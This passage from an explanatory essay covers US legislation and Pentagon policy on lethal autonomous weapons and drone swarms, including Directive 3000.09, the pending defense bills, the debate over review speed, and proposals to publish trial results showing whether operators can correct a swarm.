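The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changes to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements should help the committees notice a weakened directive or a newly approved weapon, but a list of approvals would not show whether operators can correct a swarm.

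The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go much further. According to Arms Control Today, it would write the existing review into law and require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. These reports could be especially valuable for swarms, because a misreading by one unit might reveal a fault in every unit with the same software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would bar lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

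A means of intervention could still be just a stop button, so lawmakers who want operators to be able to correct a swarm would have to ask for evidence that people have done so in trials. A separate Democratic proposal, the HALO Act, would give a human commander the final say over an autonomous weapon's actions. Gizmodo reports that it would also require detailed records of how people made decisions and selected targets.

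The House committee's bill leaves more to the Pentagon, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI that helps plan operations and develop targets. That extension is useful because the operator of the twelve drones might select the wrong six tanks on the recommendation of planning software, and a review of only the drones would miss that error.

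None of this is certain to become law. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists a motion on 27 July to begin considering the Senate bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

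### Whether the review is too slow or too weak

The argument for faster approval is serious because an enemy can change its drones in weeks, and soldiers may die while an American unit waits for approval. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo is meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

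But the senior review is probably not the main obstacle in that case, because operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against drones are already exempt. A Pentagon spokesperson also told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Up to then, the review itself could hardly have delayed a weapon, although uncertainty about it may have discouraged people from proposing one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said the old directive left officials unsure how to start the process, and the 2023 text made this clearer.

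The same history supports the opposite complaint. If seven years passed without a required review, the exemptions may be too generous, or the department may have avoided proposing weapons that needed one. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the directive "not a policy of self-restraint" because it helps the military develop autonomous weapons within existing rules. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 version did not radically change the 2012 policy. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego (2026)).

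The critics are more convincing about what the review requires. The review can end in approval without a minimum success rate, an independent test or a trial in which an operator corrects the swarm. The advocates of speed are right that paperwork alone does not make anyone safer. Steckler recommends modernising testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, and argues that severely weakening them could make soldiers less willing to use AI. For swarms, modernising could mean permanent test ranges, trained operators on call and automated tests ready before an update arrives. A company could then complete 59 trials in days, and an official could base approval on the results instead of a promise.

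### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can read the directive, the bills in Congress and the unclassified guidance for contests such as Orchestrator. They can compare a company's public demonstrations with its description of the weapon as semi-autonomous. If researchers publish a control policy and its data, others can test its concepts and residual. Wreckage can sometimes show whether a drone carried an antenna, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but an antenna would not prove that an operator had time to use it.

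The Pentagon has become less open about its reviews. In 2023 it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews for several months without getting an answer. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which vehicles confused a swarm would use them as decoys. But the 2019 statement disclosed that no reviews had been required, without revealing anything about a weapon. The department could now publish the current number of required reviews, along with the number of waivers.

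The Pentagon could also release basic trial results for a fielded swarm: how many missions had a planted error, how many of those the operators saved in time, whether those operators had helped build the system, and how often the link was down. These figures would not identify the errors or the concepts. If the Pentagon reported 57 successes in 60 independent trials, anyone could calculate that the true success rate was probably between 86 and 99 percent, and ask whether that was good enough for a weapon.
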